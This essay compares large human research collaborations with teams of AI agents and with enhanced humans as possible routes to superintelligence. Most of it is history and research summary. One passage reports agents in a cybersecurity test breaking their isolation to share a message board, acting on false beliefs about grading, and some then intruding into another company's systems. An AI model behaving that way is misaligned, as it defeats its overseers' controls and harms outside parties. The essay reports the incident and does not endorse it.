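### The Manhattan Project

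Only a handful of scientists came up with the idea of an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum on how to make a bomb from uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. They estimated that about 600 grams would sustain the chain reaction, but a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms. Even so, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges that their analysis was fundamentally sound.

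The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that it had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand at most. Most of the others built and ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium-235 and plutonium. Those two sites accounted for 84% of spending through 1945, and Los Alamos for 4%.

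About 20% of Hanford's construction workers left every month. That turnover would ruin most research groups, but the project could replace the workers it lost. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, even though spies had supplied much of the American design. The comparison with the American project is rough because Soviet industry started from a weaker position, but it suggests that most of the labor went into production and that knowing the design saved little of it.

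General Leslie Groves had overall command of the Manhattan Project. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a small policy committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and the government's wartime science office. Groves kept most workers from learning what other parts of the project were doing. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical components.

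Los Alamos had more internal communication. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, ran four divisions: theory, experimental physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and ordnance. According to the Department of Energy's *Basic Research at Los Alamos*, a committee of group leaders kept the divisions in touch from day to day, and much of the work was "extremely tedious".

The scientists didn't have all the ideas they needed at the start. Their first design for a plutonium bomb fired one piece of the metal at another, but measurements showed that plutonium gave off so many stray neutrons that the reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. The alternative was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had been studying this with a small group since 1943. In July 1944 Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion. According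 to Atomic Archive, bomber crews began training that September, before the researchers had a clear path to a working weapon. A few people had this idea too, but a large organization turned it into a bomb and had it ready to test by July 1945.

### The Human Genome Project

In 1985 and 1986 Robert Sinsheimer, Charles DeLisi and Renato Dulbecco separately proposed reading the entire human genome, a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. They didn't need a new theory, because Frederick Sanger's laboratory had published a practical way to read DNA in 1977. The project ran from 1990 to 2003, and 20 centers in six countries did the main sequencing. The 2004 paper on the finished sequence credited about 2,800 researchers.

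The centers cut the genome into overlapping fragments of roughly 150,000 letters and divided them among themselves. Reading the fragments is even easier to divide than working out what each gene does, because a center can read one fragment without knowing what the others contain. The overlaps also let the centers check one another's work.

Leaders of the Human Genome Project's five largest centers settled many problems in weekly telephone calls. In 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to release new sequences within a day. Scientists have good reasons to hold back data until they can publish, but Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on Reinventing Discovery* (2016) explains that the funders solved this problem by making funding conditional on sharing.

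Assembling the DNA fragments was harder to divide among many people. In 2000 the Human Genome Project was racing a company, Celera, and had no program that could assemble its draft. Jim Kent, a graduate student in California, wrote one in about four weeks. The 2003 sequence still lacked about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the sequencing machines of the time couldn't read. Hiring more people to run those machines would not have helped much. Roughly a hundred scientists completed the sequence in 2022 with newer machines.

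### ATLAS and CMS

In 1964 six theorists published three papers that explained how elementary particles could have mass. One of them, Peter Higgs, pointed out that the explanation implied a new particle. In 2012 ATLAS and CMS, two collaborations at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, announced that they had found it. By then they had been working for about 20 years, and each discovery paper had roughly 3,000 authors.

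Each collaboration's members work for universities and laboratories, which get their money from their own governments. At the time of the discovery, each collaboration included more than 170 of these institutions. Their representatives elect a spokesperson and vote on major decisions, so no single commander is in charge. Each institution agrees in writing which parts of the detector it will build and maintain.

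The physicists generally decided how to analyze the data before looking at the part where the new particle might appear, so that they couldn't adjust their methods to produce a discovery. Colleagues reviewed each analysis, and every member could comment on a paper before publication. CERN also spent heavily to guard against mistakes that everyone in a group shares. ATLAS and CMS built detectors of different designs and analyzed their data separately, so the same error was unlikely to affect both.

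No individual could have discovered the Higgs boson. A superintelligence couldn't have discovered it by thought alone, because testing the theory required a machine that wasn't built until decades later. ATLAS and CMS are therefore good evidence that thousands of people can build and run something extremely complicated without a single boss, but weaker evidence about whether thousands of people could come up with the theory.

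### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians need little equipment, so we can see more easily how they divide the thinking in a large project. A *group* is, roughly, a complete set of symmetries, such as all the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. *Finite simple groups* are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians proved that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles, most published between 1955 and 2004.

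Richard Brauer suggested in 1954 that mathematicians could identify a simple group from a small part of its structure. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof that ruled out a large class of possible groups and made a full classification seem feasible. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for completing the classification. The plan separated the remaining groups into types, so mathematicians could work on different types at the same time.

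The parts of the proof fit together largely because a small community of specialists trusted one another and Gorenstein kept track of what remained. But when he announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, the part about one type of group, the "quasithin" groups, depended on a manuscript of about 800 pages that its author had never finished. Many mathematicians relied on the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a new proof of about 1,200 pages.

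Aschbacher has written that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups is so long that it almost certainly contains errors, though probably none that are hard to fix. Few people have ever understood all of it, which shows that an organization can produce a result that almost none of its members could reconstruct. Before he died in 1992, Gorenstein began writing a simpler version with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, partly so that younger mathematicians could follow it.

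### Polymath

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to help solve a research problem on his blog. According to *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, his ideal was a solution with "no single individual having to think all that hard". A sort of super-mathematician, spread over many brains, would do the hard thinking.

The problem concerned a version of tic-tac-toe on boards with many dimensions. The *density Hales–Jewett theorem* implies that filling any fixed share of the squares, even 1%, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. A difficult proof from 1991 used tools from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one, at least for an important special case.

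After about six weeks, Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The participants had found a proof of the full theorem by a different route from the one he had suggested. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted 23 people who had made notable mathematical contributions in the first seven weeks, and more than 1,000 mathematical comments. Gowers said the process was to normal research "as driving is to pushing a car". But he had expected dozens of contributors, and the number settled to "a handful", all of whom he knew personally, though the Mathematical Association of America (2009) lists a high school teacher among the early participants.

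Gowers started a series of such projects, and in most of them a few people did most of the writing. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) examined five that led to published papers, with 57 to 199 contributors each. In four of the five, including the first, the most active 10% wrote about 80% of the posts.

However, someone can write many posts without contributing much. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) found that almost everyone in the first project made a contribution that strongly influenced the work, although leadership was also important. Gargiulo and colleagues found that a single post by an occasional participant could send a project in a new direction. This is perhaps the best argument for opening a problem to many people, since nobody knows in advance who will write such a post.

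*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compares these projects with smaller ones in which people solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the same way. A few people did a larger share of the work on the research problems. That could mean that fewer people can contribute as problems get harder, but research projects also last much longer, which gives people more time to drop out.

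In the eighth project, the Polymath group improved on individuals' ideas. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers less than 70 million apart. The group refined his techniques and reduced the gap to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that reduced the gap to 600. The group combined the two approaches and reached 246, as ThatsMaths' *Massive Collaboration in Maths* (2019) describes.

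Credit for the fifth project is more mixed. The participants worked on a problem of Paul Erdős about sequences of plus and minus ones but couldn't solve it. Terence Tao, who had taken part, solved it in 2015. His proof used a simplification the group had found, and a commenter on his blog had alerted him to a connection with his other work. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet* rightly counts this as a Polymath contribution, but it was one person who combined the ideas into a proof, several years later.

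### The Equational Theories Project

Polymath needed experienced mathematicians to read the comments and judge which were right. In September 2024 Tao started a project that left most of this checking to a computer. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 50 people took part, some without graduate training in mathematics.

The Equational Theories Project studied rules for combining two things to get a third, as addition combines two numbers. One possible law for such a rule is that order doesn't matter, so combining x with y gives the same result as combining y with x. Another is that grouping doesn't matter. Averaging two numbers obeys the first law but not the second, so the first law does not imply the second. The project listed 4,694 simple laws and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second.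 By April 2025 it had answered all 22,028,942 of these questions.

Anyone could propose an answer, but answers entered the final record only with a proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. So contributors didn't have to trust a stranger's ability or even understand their method. The computer check was useful because many of the informal proofs contained serious errors. To prevent duplicated work, the project's software let only one person at a time claim each task.

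Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so experienced members had to review the definitions and theorems. They also created tasks, helped people who were stuck and repaired the software. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the senior scientists in a large laboratory, who spend most of their time managing. There were too few of them at first, and members built their own version of a mathematical theory before discovering that Lean's standard library already had one.

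Answering the 22 million questions took far fewer than 22 million separate insights. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Using this and another shortcut, the project had to prove only about 600,000 answers directly. More than 96% of the negative answers came from a computer search through all the rules for combining two to four objects. But perhaps two dozen negative answers each needed its own delicate construction. The hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean, which several people wrote.

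Tao's group had chosen a problem that suited a crowd. It consisted of many independent questions, ranging from trivial to very hard, so people could make progress without solving the hardest ones. Bolan and colleagues note that mathematicians usually face a few extremely hard problems on which partial progress is difficult to record. They encountered such a problem themselves when they asked the same questions about finite collections of objects. One question and its mirror image were still open when they published in December 2025, despite extensive efforts.

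### Agreement about what counts as progress

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who helped organize Polymath, says in his 2011 book *Reinventing Discovery* that to expand this kind of collaboration, participants need a "shared praxis", a common body of knowledge and techniques that lets them agree on which contributions are good. Inside Story's review of the book lists the fine arts, politics and much of economics as fields that lack one.

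In an interview with Gilbert, Nielsen said, "We don't yet have a group da Vinci." He also contrasted scientific problems with the question of whether to lower the legal drinking age. When someone suggests a good idea for solving a scientific problem, others can recognize it and build on it. But people who disagree about whether anyone should drink at all will not agree on what counts as progress, so their discussion splits over that disagreement.

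This agrees with the experiments in which groups did best when their members could demonstrate that an answer was right. It also suggests that large organizations are less useful for strategy, where people often disagree about goals. But the condition is probably not sufficient, because the specialists in finite groups had shared methods and still accepted an incomplete proof.

### Projects that fall short

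All of these projects are famous because they succeeded. Europe's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, involved some 500 scientists and cost about €600 million. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said that a computer simulation of the whole human brain was possible within a decade. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its aims and management, and the project dissolved its three-person executive committee the next year. It went on to produce detailed brain maps and useful software, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

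The project could divide its work among laboratories as easily as the genome project did. But it lacked agreement on which details of the brain a simulation had to include, so neuroscientists could not tell whether a larger simulation was better. Management disputes also contributed to the project's failure, and we can't tell from one case which problem mattered more.

Polymath is a fairer sample because its failures are public. Only about six of the first 16 projects led to a peer-reviewed publication, according to Gargiulo and colleagues. Nielsen told Gilbert that this is normal for research, and that people who rarely fail are choosing problems that are too easy.

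### Insight and execution

Large groups have done things no individual could, such as refining uranium and building particle detectors. The classification of finite simple groups may be another example, since a mathematician who wrote 100 pages of original proof a year would need a century to write 10,000.

The other reading is that the large groups mostly carried out and checked work at scale, while individuals or small teams supplied the main insights. This fits most of the cases better. The bomb, the Higgs particle and the bounds on prime gaps all began as proposals by a few people, which many others then built, tested or refined. Even the century of mathematical writing reflects a limit on speed that a much faster mind would not face.

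However, insight and execution are hard to separate. Implosion and Kent's program both had to be invented partway through a project. Nielsen's *Update on the Polymath project* describes the first week of Gowers's experiment as excellent mathematicians following up every lead, watching many ideas fail, and slowly adding small insights together. If breakthroughs usually happen this way, large groups can share more of the work than the stories about founders suggest.

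Every idea has to occur to somebody first, so a short list of founders doesn't prove that large institutions are bad at having ideas. They might have more ideas because they employ more people who could have them. But the 1964 papers, like calculus and natural selection, were a simultaneous discovery. Higgs, working alone, and two other groups separately reached essentially the same idea within months of each other, so more theorists might only have produced a fourth paper on it.

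## Tests on teams of AI agents

A superintelligence might itself be a large organization. Genewein and colleagues list big collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. An *agent* here is a program built on a language model that can use tools and take many steps without a person's help. If coordination costs come mostly from human limits, such as slow speech and short working days, a collective of agents would avoid most of them. If they come from dividing work itself, the collective would face them too, and any lead over human organizations would need another source. Experiments on teams of current agents can start to separate the two kinds of cost.

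### What changes when the workers are software

A company that needs another experienced engineer may search for months and then spend more months training the new hire. A developer can copy an AI agent exactly, including everything it has recorded about the project, so copying would remove the month of training in Brooks's example of the late software project.

Agents can also share their experience more fully than people can because, as Imas and colleagues note, one copy of a model can pass its complete working state to another. An operator can speed up agents by spending more on computing, but can't speed up employees this way.

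Adding agents is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, the same workload would be about 4,000 times cheaper after six years. The number of human researchers can't grow nearly that fast.

But an agent still has to process whatever it receives. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Agensh* that a single agent has one stream of actions and one *context window*, which limits how much text it can take into account at once. If another agent passes on its complete notes, the agent has to read them and does nothing else while it reads.

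### A team of nine

Zarov and colleagues trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work in organizations of up to nine agents. One agent acts as chief executive, decides which roles a task needs and hires up to eight specialists. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read its teammates' full work records. All the agents run the same model, and in training they all received the same reward for the organization's result, so they had no competing incentives like those that careers create among employees.

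This is not a frontier model. The strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so the comparisons between set-ups matter more than the scores themselves. These are the results on a benchmark of difficult mathematical proofs:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 23.8% |
| One agent, made to write as much as the eight-specialist organization | 38.8% |
| Eight agents working separately, with one answer selected | 34.8% |
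| Organization with up to two specialists | 43.7% |
| Organization with up to four specialists | 45.2% |
| Organization with up to eight specialists | 39.0% |

The largest organization scored far higher than a single agent, but only slightly higher than a single agent that thought for longer. Across the 11 benchmarks on which this organization beat a single agent, the agent achieved about four fifths of the overall gain by thinking longer. The smaller organizations did even better on proofs, so teamwork probably helped there, but eight specialists seem to have been too many.

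The larger benefit was speed. The eight-specialist organization took 48 minutes per proof problem, compared with 132 minutes for the agent that thought longer, and on average it was about three times as fast. These times are calculated and leave out delays from busy servers. Some of the nine agents' work had to wait for other work, which kept them from being nine times as fast. On most benchmarks, between 26% and 50% of what the organization wrote belonged to its longest chain of dependent steps. By the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, that alone would limit the speedup to between two and four times.

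On long tasks, the share of working time that agents spent on coordination rose from 12% with one specialist (two agents in total) to 30% with eight (nine in total). That leaves about 1.8 agents' worth of time for the task in the smaller team and 6.3 in the larger one, so the larger team still gets more done, but each member contributes less.

Some of that coordination was useful. Organizations scored below the average for their task if they coordinated either very little or heavily. The best share was 5% to 15% for small teams and 15% to 20% for large ones, so the largest teams, at 30%, were apparently coordinating too much.

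The eight-specialist organization lowered coding scores, from 48.3% to 41.6% on a set of tasks in a computer terminal and from 27.5% to 23.5% on hard repairs to existing software. Two specialists had raised the repair score to 35.3%, which again suggests that a small team worked best.

The agents also had to learn how to work together. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same set-up, each did worse as an organization than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This may simply be because those models were unfamiliar with the tools.

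During training, the chief executives began to hire lead engineers for software projects. Each lead wrote much of the program, while the other specialists read, tested and extended the lead's work. Coordination made up 6.5% of the leads' actions and 31% of the other specialists'. Zarov and colleagues compare this arrangement to the "surgical team" in Brooks's book, in which one programmer does the central work and everybody else supports that person.

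Brooks recommended that arrangement for people in 1975, and the model learned a similar one for software from training that rewarded only results. Perhaps the arrangement suits programming whether people or AI agents do it. But the model had also learned from text that people wrote, so it may have been imitating them.

### What more agents add

Earlier models lost much more from working in teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), cited by Imas and colleagues, found that adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39% to 70%. Each step in such tasks depends on the one before, so extra agents can do little in parallel, and every handover can lose information. The figures are probably out of date, but the same problems would affect any team of models or people.

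The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), has estimated how quickly the benefit of extra agents diminishes. He found that four agents together needed about twice as many *tokens* (the word fragments that language models read and write) as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four needed half as many as the single agent, so in theory they could finish in half the time. Ten agents achieve as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens.

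Clark notes that economists describe teams of people in the same way, using a parameter λ called the duplication exponent. Imas and colleagues give Ord's range for AI agents as 0.48 to 0.68, which falls within the wide range of estimates for human research. The comparison is loose because the human figures describe whole industries, while Ord's describe agents working on a task together. Still, adding agents also seems to bring diminishing returns. With an exponent in Ord's range, a team needs between 30 and 120 agents to work ten times as fast as one agent, and it uses 3 to 12 times as many tokens.

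Longer thinking does better in other tests too when time doesn't matter. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared two ways of spending tokens on competitive programming problems. Repeatedly checking and revising one solution used tokens more efficiently than starting many solutions at once, but it took longer. When further revision stopped helping, running up to 16 of these revision chains in parallel raised the score further. So parallel work can improve on what one chain of thought achieves, at least with a given model and method.

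Discussion between agents also has limits. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), agents debated their answers to exam questions. Accuracy improved as the number of agents rose to four, then fell with more. Extra rounds of debate didn't help.

Much larger teams can be useful when the task is big enough. Zhan and colleagues tested agents on the five hardest of a benchmark's 200 tasks, which involved rebuilding existing programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. The agents had no manager. Each one announced which part it would work on, settled any overlap with the others by message, and merged its finished work into a shared copy.

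| Agents | Average share of tests passed, five programs | Share passed on pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

Pandoc, one of the five programs, converts documents between formats. On that task, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while one agent hadn't reached 30% after two hours. Going from 128 agents to 1,024 raised the pass rate by only four percentage points.

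These results look better for teams than Zarov and colleagues' coding results, probably because the model and the tasks both differed. Pandoc has about 100,000 lines of code, so there is plenty of separate work to divide among agents, whereas a repair may only require finding one mistake. Zhan and colleagues didn't test whether a single agent would have caught up with more than six hours.

Putting many agents in one place does very little by itself. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents. The researchers posted hard exam questions, problems that required combining information from several contributors, and simple games such as counting in turn. MoltBook's agents did far worse on the exam questions than individual frontier models did. Most posts received no reply. When agents did reply to a problem that required combining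 information, they often combined it correctly.

MoltBook's agents had no shared goal and no reason to answer, so it isn't much like a research institute. A difficult physics question posted on a social network for people might not get a much better response. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that collective intelligence appears automatically once a population is large enough.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

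In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents did it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Extra workers had seemed least useful for single deep problems like this one.

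If all 10,000 agents worked throughout the 88 hours, they used about 100 years of agent time. With an exponent in Ord's range, they would have achieved as much as one agent could in ten months to five years. This assumes that the exponent holds for such a large team and that a single agent could keep making progress for that long. If so, the team finished much sooner than a single agent would have, although most of its effort was wasted.

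Noam Brown of OpenAI discussed the proof in a podcast interview, *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026). *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* (许 [Xu]), a Chinese report on the interview, quotes him as saying that the success came mainly from a very strong general model, and that using many agents deserved at most 10% of the credit. Brown also said that adding agents doesn't speed up work in proportion, because they duplicate one another's work, spend time communicating, and each see only part of the relevant information.

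Using a crude conversion, Patel estimated that the agents did the equivalent of about 4,000 years of one person's thinking. About 150 mathematicians working full time since 2000 would have put in as many years. Human institutions could fund that much work, though they could not finish it in 88 hours, and nobody knows whether it would have been enough.

OpenAI researchers also found it hard to get agents to divide work. Imas and colleagues report that training for teamwork easily gets stuck with each agent working independently. This is probably because agents divide work badly at first, so they score lower than they would alone, and the training rewards them for going back to working alone.

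That difficulty may not last. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, the management researcher Mollick (2026) writes of having expected that people would need to design organizations for AI agents as carefully as they design companies, but now thinks this was a mistake because AI can also learn to organize work. Once one model has learned this, every copy of it has too, whereas each new human manager has to learn it individually.

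Credit for the proof is in dispute. Willison (2026) describes a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it.

If Buckmaster is right, the case resembles many large human projects, in which a few people had the founding idea and a large group carried it out, but OpenAI says the agents found the method themselves. Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof in November that solutions to the equations can blow up even without an outside force. Two people with strong AI tools could therefore make comparable progress, which fits Brown's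 view that the model mattered more than the size of the team.

### Which costs are human

Some coordination costs shrink when the workers are software. Nobody has to train a copy, and a team that loses an agent can replace it immediately. Agents can work through the night and read a colleague's full notes in the time a person needs to read one page. A developer can also give them all the same goal.

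Copies of the same model don't necessarily trust each other. Zarov and colleagues had eight copies of their model play a game in which each could take a small guaranteed reward or try for a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share choosing to cooperate fell from 98% to 56% during training. Agents that took the guaranteed reward wrote that they couldn't rely on enough of the others. Copies can be even less certain what the others will do once each has seen different information.

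Other costs remain because they come from the work itself. Steps that need earlier results still have to wait, and somebody has to decide how to split the task and then fit the parts together. Zhan and colleagues' largest team included several agents that specialized in merging other agents' code. The team needed this job done even though its agents had none of the social reasons people have for creating such a job.

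Copies of the same model may be more likely to share mistakes. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board during a cybersecurity test. Imas and colleagues report that the agents exchanged 70,000 messages based on false beliefs about how the test was graded, and that 700 of the agents went on to break into another company's systems. The messages did not correct the error. A developer could reduce this risk by mixing models.

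So far, agents seem to remain below the threshold at which, in Imas and colleagues' model, organizations would keep getting more productive per member as they grow. An AI collective's lead over a human organization would probably come mostly from the speed, ability and number of its members. It could also tolerate far more duplicated work, since an AI company can rent more computers much more easily than a research field can find more people.

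## Networks of cognitively enhanced people

If superintelligent machines were banned, people could still improve themselves. A research institute could recruit more capable members, give them better tools for deliberating together, or perhaps one day connect their brains. Each of these changes would reduce different coordination costs.

Genetic selection is one proposed way to give an organization more capable members. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that parents who chose the best of ten embryos could raise their child's expected IQ by about 11.5 points, if genetic tests predicted intelligence much better than they do now. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The organization would have to wait more than twenty years for the children to grow up.

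### Do abler people make abler groups?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*, or general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for a similar factor in groups by testing 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. In the first of its two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and planning a shopping trip.

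Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues named *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. *c* correlated weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Its correlation with how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes was somewhat higher (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores.

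If these correlations reflect cause and effect, enhancing everyone would help surprisingly little. For groups of three people chosen at random from the general population, a correlation of 0.15 implies that raising each member's IQ by 15 points would move a median group only to about the 60th percentile of unenhanced groups.

Groups also played checkers against a computer at the end of the first study. Their results correlated at 0.52 with c but only 0.18 with their members' average intelligence. With 40 groups, though, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.5.

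### The dispute over individual ability

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these results. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the c factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. The average correlation between members' IQ and c was 0.10 in the collaborators' studies and 0.32 in independent ones, although only two studies of each kind reported it. Most of the reviewed studies were also too small to detect the relationships being tested.

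Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported the sharpest disagreement in 2017. They ran three studies with 312 people in 106 groups and concluded that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.9. That figure comes from a statistical model of underlying ability, so it isn't directly comparable with Woolley and colleagues' 0.15, but the gap is far too large for the difference in method to explain fully.

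Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta used tasks that resemble IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters, which depend less on cooperation than typing a text together or planning a shopping trip. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.65 between individual and collective intelligence among 105 pairs of students solving problems with a single right answer. With that correlation, adding 15 IQ points to both members of an average pair would raise the pair to about the 82nd percentile of collective intelligence.

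The 0.65 partly reflects the study's design. Individuals answered the odd-numbered questions of a test of visual patterns, and pairs answered the even-numbered questions as one of their three tasks, so the two sets of scores would be expected to be related. But the other two tasks were different, and ability still predicted results after Blanchard and colleagues adjusted for members' confidence and skill at recognizing emotions.

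Equal turn-taking made no measurable difference to these pairs. In fact, the pairs that improved most by working together shared the talking less equally than the low-scoring pairs, perhaps because the person who knew more took the lead. An institute that insisted on equal speaking time might therefore do worse on problems where one member knows the answer.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), a team that included Woolley, defended the c factor in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* with data from 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They found that how a group worked together predicted c best, followed by its members' individual skill. How the group worked together was about twice as important as individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing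 teams*, object that the analysis covered only the team's own studies and left out published work by others, most of which contradicts its findings.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro also tested 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors described the groups' scores better than one. Individual and collective intelligence each correlated moderately, between 0.40 and 0.47, with students' marks on group assignments at university. The sample was small, but the assignments were real work, and members' own ability evidently mattered for them.

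I think the evidence favors the critics on problems with checkable answers, as in much of mathematics and science. Woolley and colleagues may be closer to the truth about tasks like negotiation, and strategy involves both kinds of work.

### Beyond the tested range

No one in these groups had abilities beyond the present human range. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, members took an 18-question intelligence test, and group averages ranged from 4 to 12.7 correct answers. A correlation within that range is weak evidence about a group whose members would all answer all 18 questions correctly.

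Psychologists' experiments on groups can show how ability affects performance on problems that ordinary groups can partly solve, but not how much enhancement would help with problems that nobody can solve yet. Psychologists avoid tasks that every group would fail because they want scores that vary. If a hundred groups of ordinary people had an hour to prove an unproved conjecture, all of them would fail, so their scores would not correlate with intelligence, even though they failed because they lacked ability.

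The high correlations can't safely be extrapolated to enhanced people either, because once everyone in a group is able enough to do the puzzles, something else, such as how well they listen to one another, may limit the group's performance.

### What abler members would save

More capable people could reduce coordination costs without communicating any faster, because a project would need fewer of them. If each person could master two subjects instead of one, an invention that draws on four subjects would take two people instead of four. This would counteract the burden of knowledge.

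People who can hold more in mind can each take on a larger piece of a problem, so they would less often have to divide it in an awkward place.

Enhancement should also improve the ideas people propose and the choice among them. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, raising everyone's average by one standard deviation would help a group of a thousand people as much as making the group about fifty times larger. Better judges would add to this gain, since an institute that now overlooks its best proposals could start to recognize them.

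Conflicts of interest might shrink too. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped people by intelligence and had them play repeated games in which each player could cooperate with or exploit the other. Over many rounds, the more intelligent groups learned to cooperate considerably more. The players had only small sums of money at stake, so it is hard to say whether abler scientists would also compete less for credit or just compete for it more skillfully.

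Enhanced people would still have to explain their ideas in speech or writing. In Imas and colleagues' terms, enhancement would mainly raise competence, which doesn't by itself make larger organizations more efficient. Enhancement could even make explanation harder, because people who can work out more alone have more to explain to their colleagues.

### Conversations among hundreds

Better tools could make explanation more efficient without changing the people. Louis Rosenberg of the company Unanimous AI describes one such tool in *Collective superintelligence*, a 2025 book chapter. Conversation works best among about four to seven people. With ten or twelve it becomes a series of monologues, and with more than about twenty it becomes a presentation to an audience. If 100 people split an hour-long meeting equally, each has 36 seconds to speak.

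Rosenberg's method, *conversational swarm intelligence*, divides a large group into small ones that talk at the same time. With about seven people in each, everyone has more than eight minutes an hour to speak. A language model processes each conversation, identifies the main points and sends them to models in other groups, which present them as a participant would. A good argument can then spread through the whole group, while someone who talks too much can dominate only one conversation.

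Rosenberg reports these experiments:

| People | Task | Result with the swarm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 240 | Estimate the number of gumballs in a jar | 12% error | 55% for the average individual, 25% for the combined estimates |
| 35 | IQ test | Score of 128 | 100 for the median individual, 115 for combined answers |
| 75 | Think of unusual uses for objects | Most people preferred the swarm | One large chat room |
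| 25 | Choose fantasy baseball teams for ten weeks | 73rd percentile | 50th percentile for the average member |

These results come from Unanimous AI, the company that sells the method. Its staff carried out the IQ and brainstorming studies with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

The improvement over simply combining answers is impressive if it holds up. But Rosenberg writes that the goal should be to outperform every participant, and the comparisons don't show this. If the IQ scores of 35 people vary as much as they do in the general population, the highest will be about 132 on average. The swarm's 128 is therefore about what the group's best member would be expected to score alone. The swarm would still be useful if nobody knew who that member was, but an employer could find out with the same IQ test.

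The brainstorming result is based on participants' opinions rather than judges' scores of the ideas. A majority said that the swarm was more productive and produced better solutions. A second kind of AI model also gave the baseball teams player statistics, so some of their success may have come from better information.

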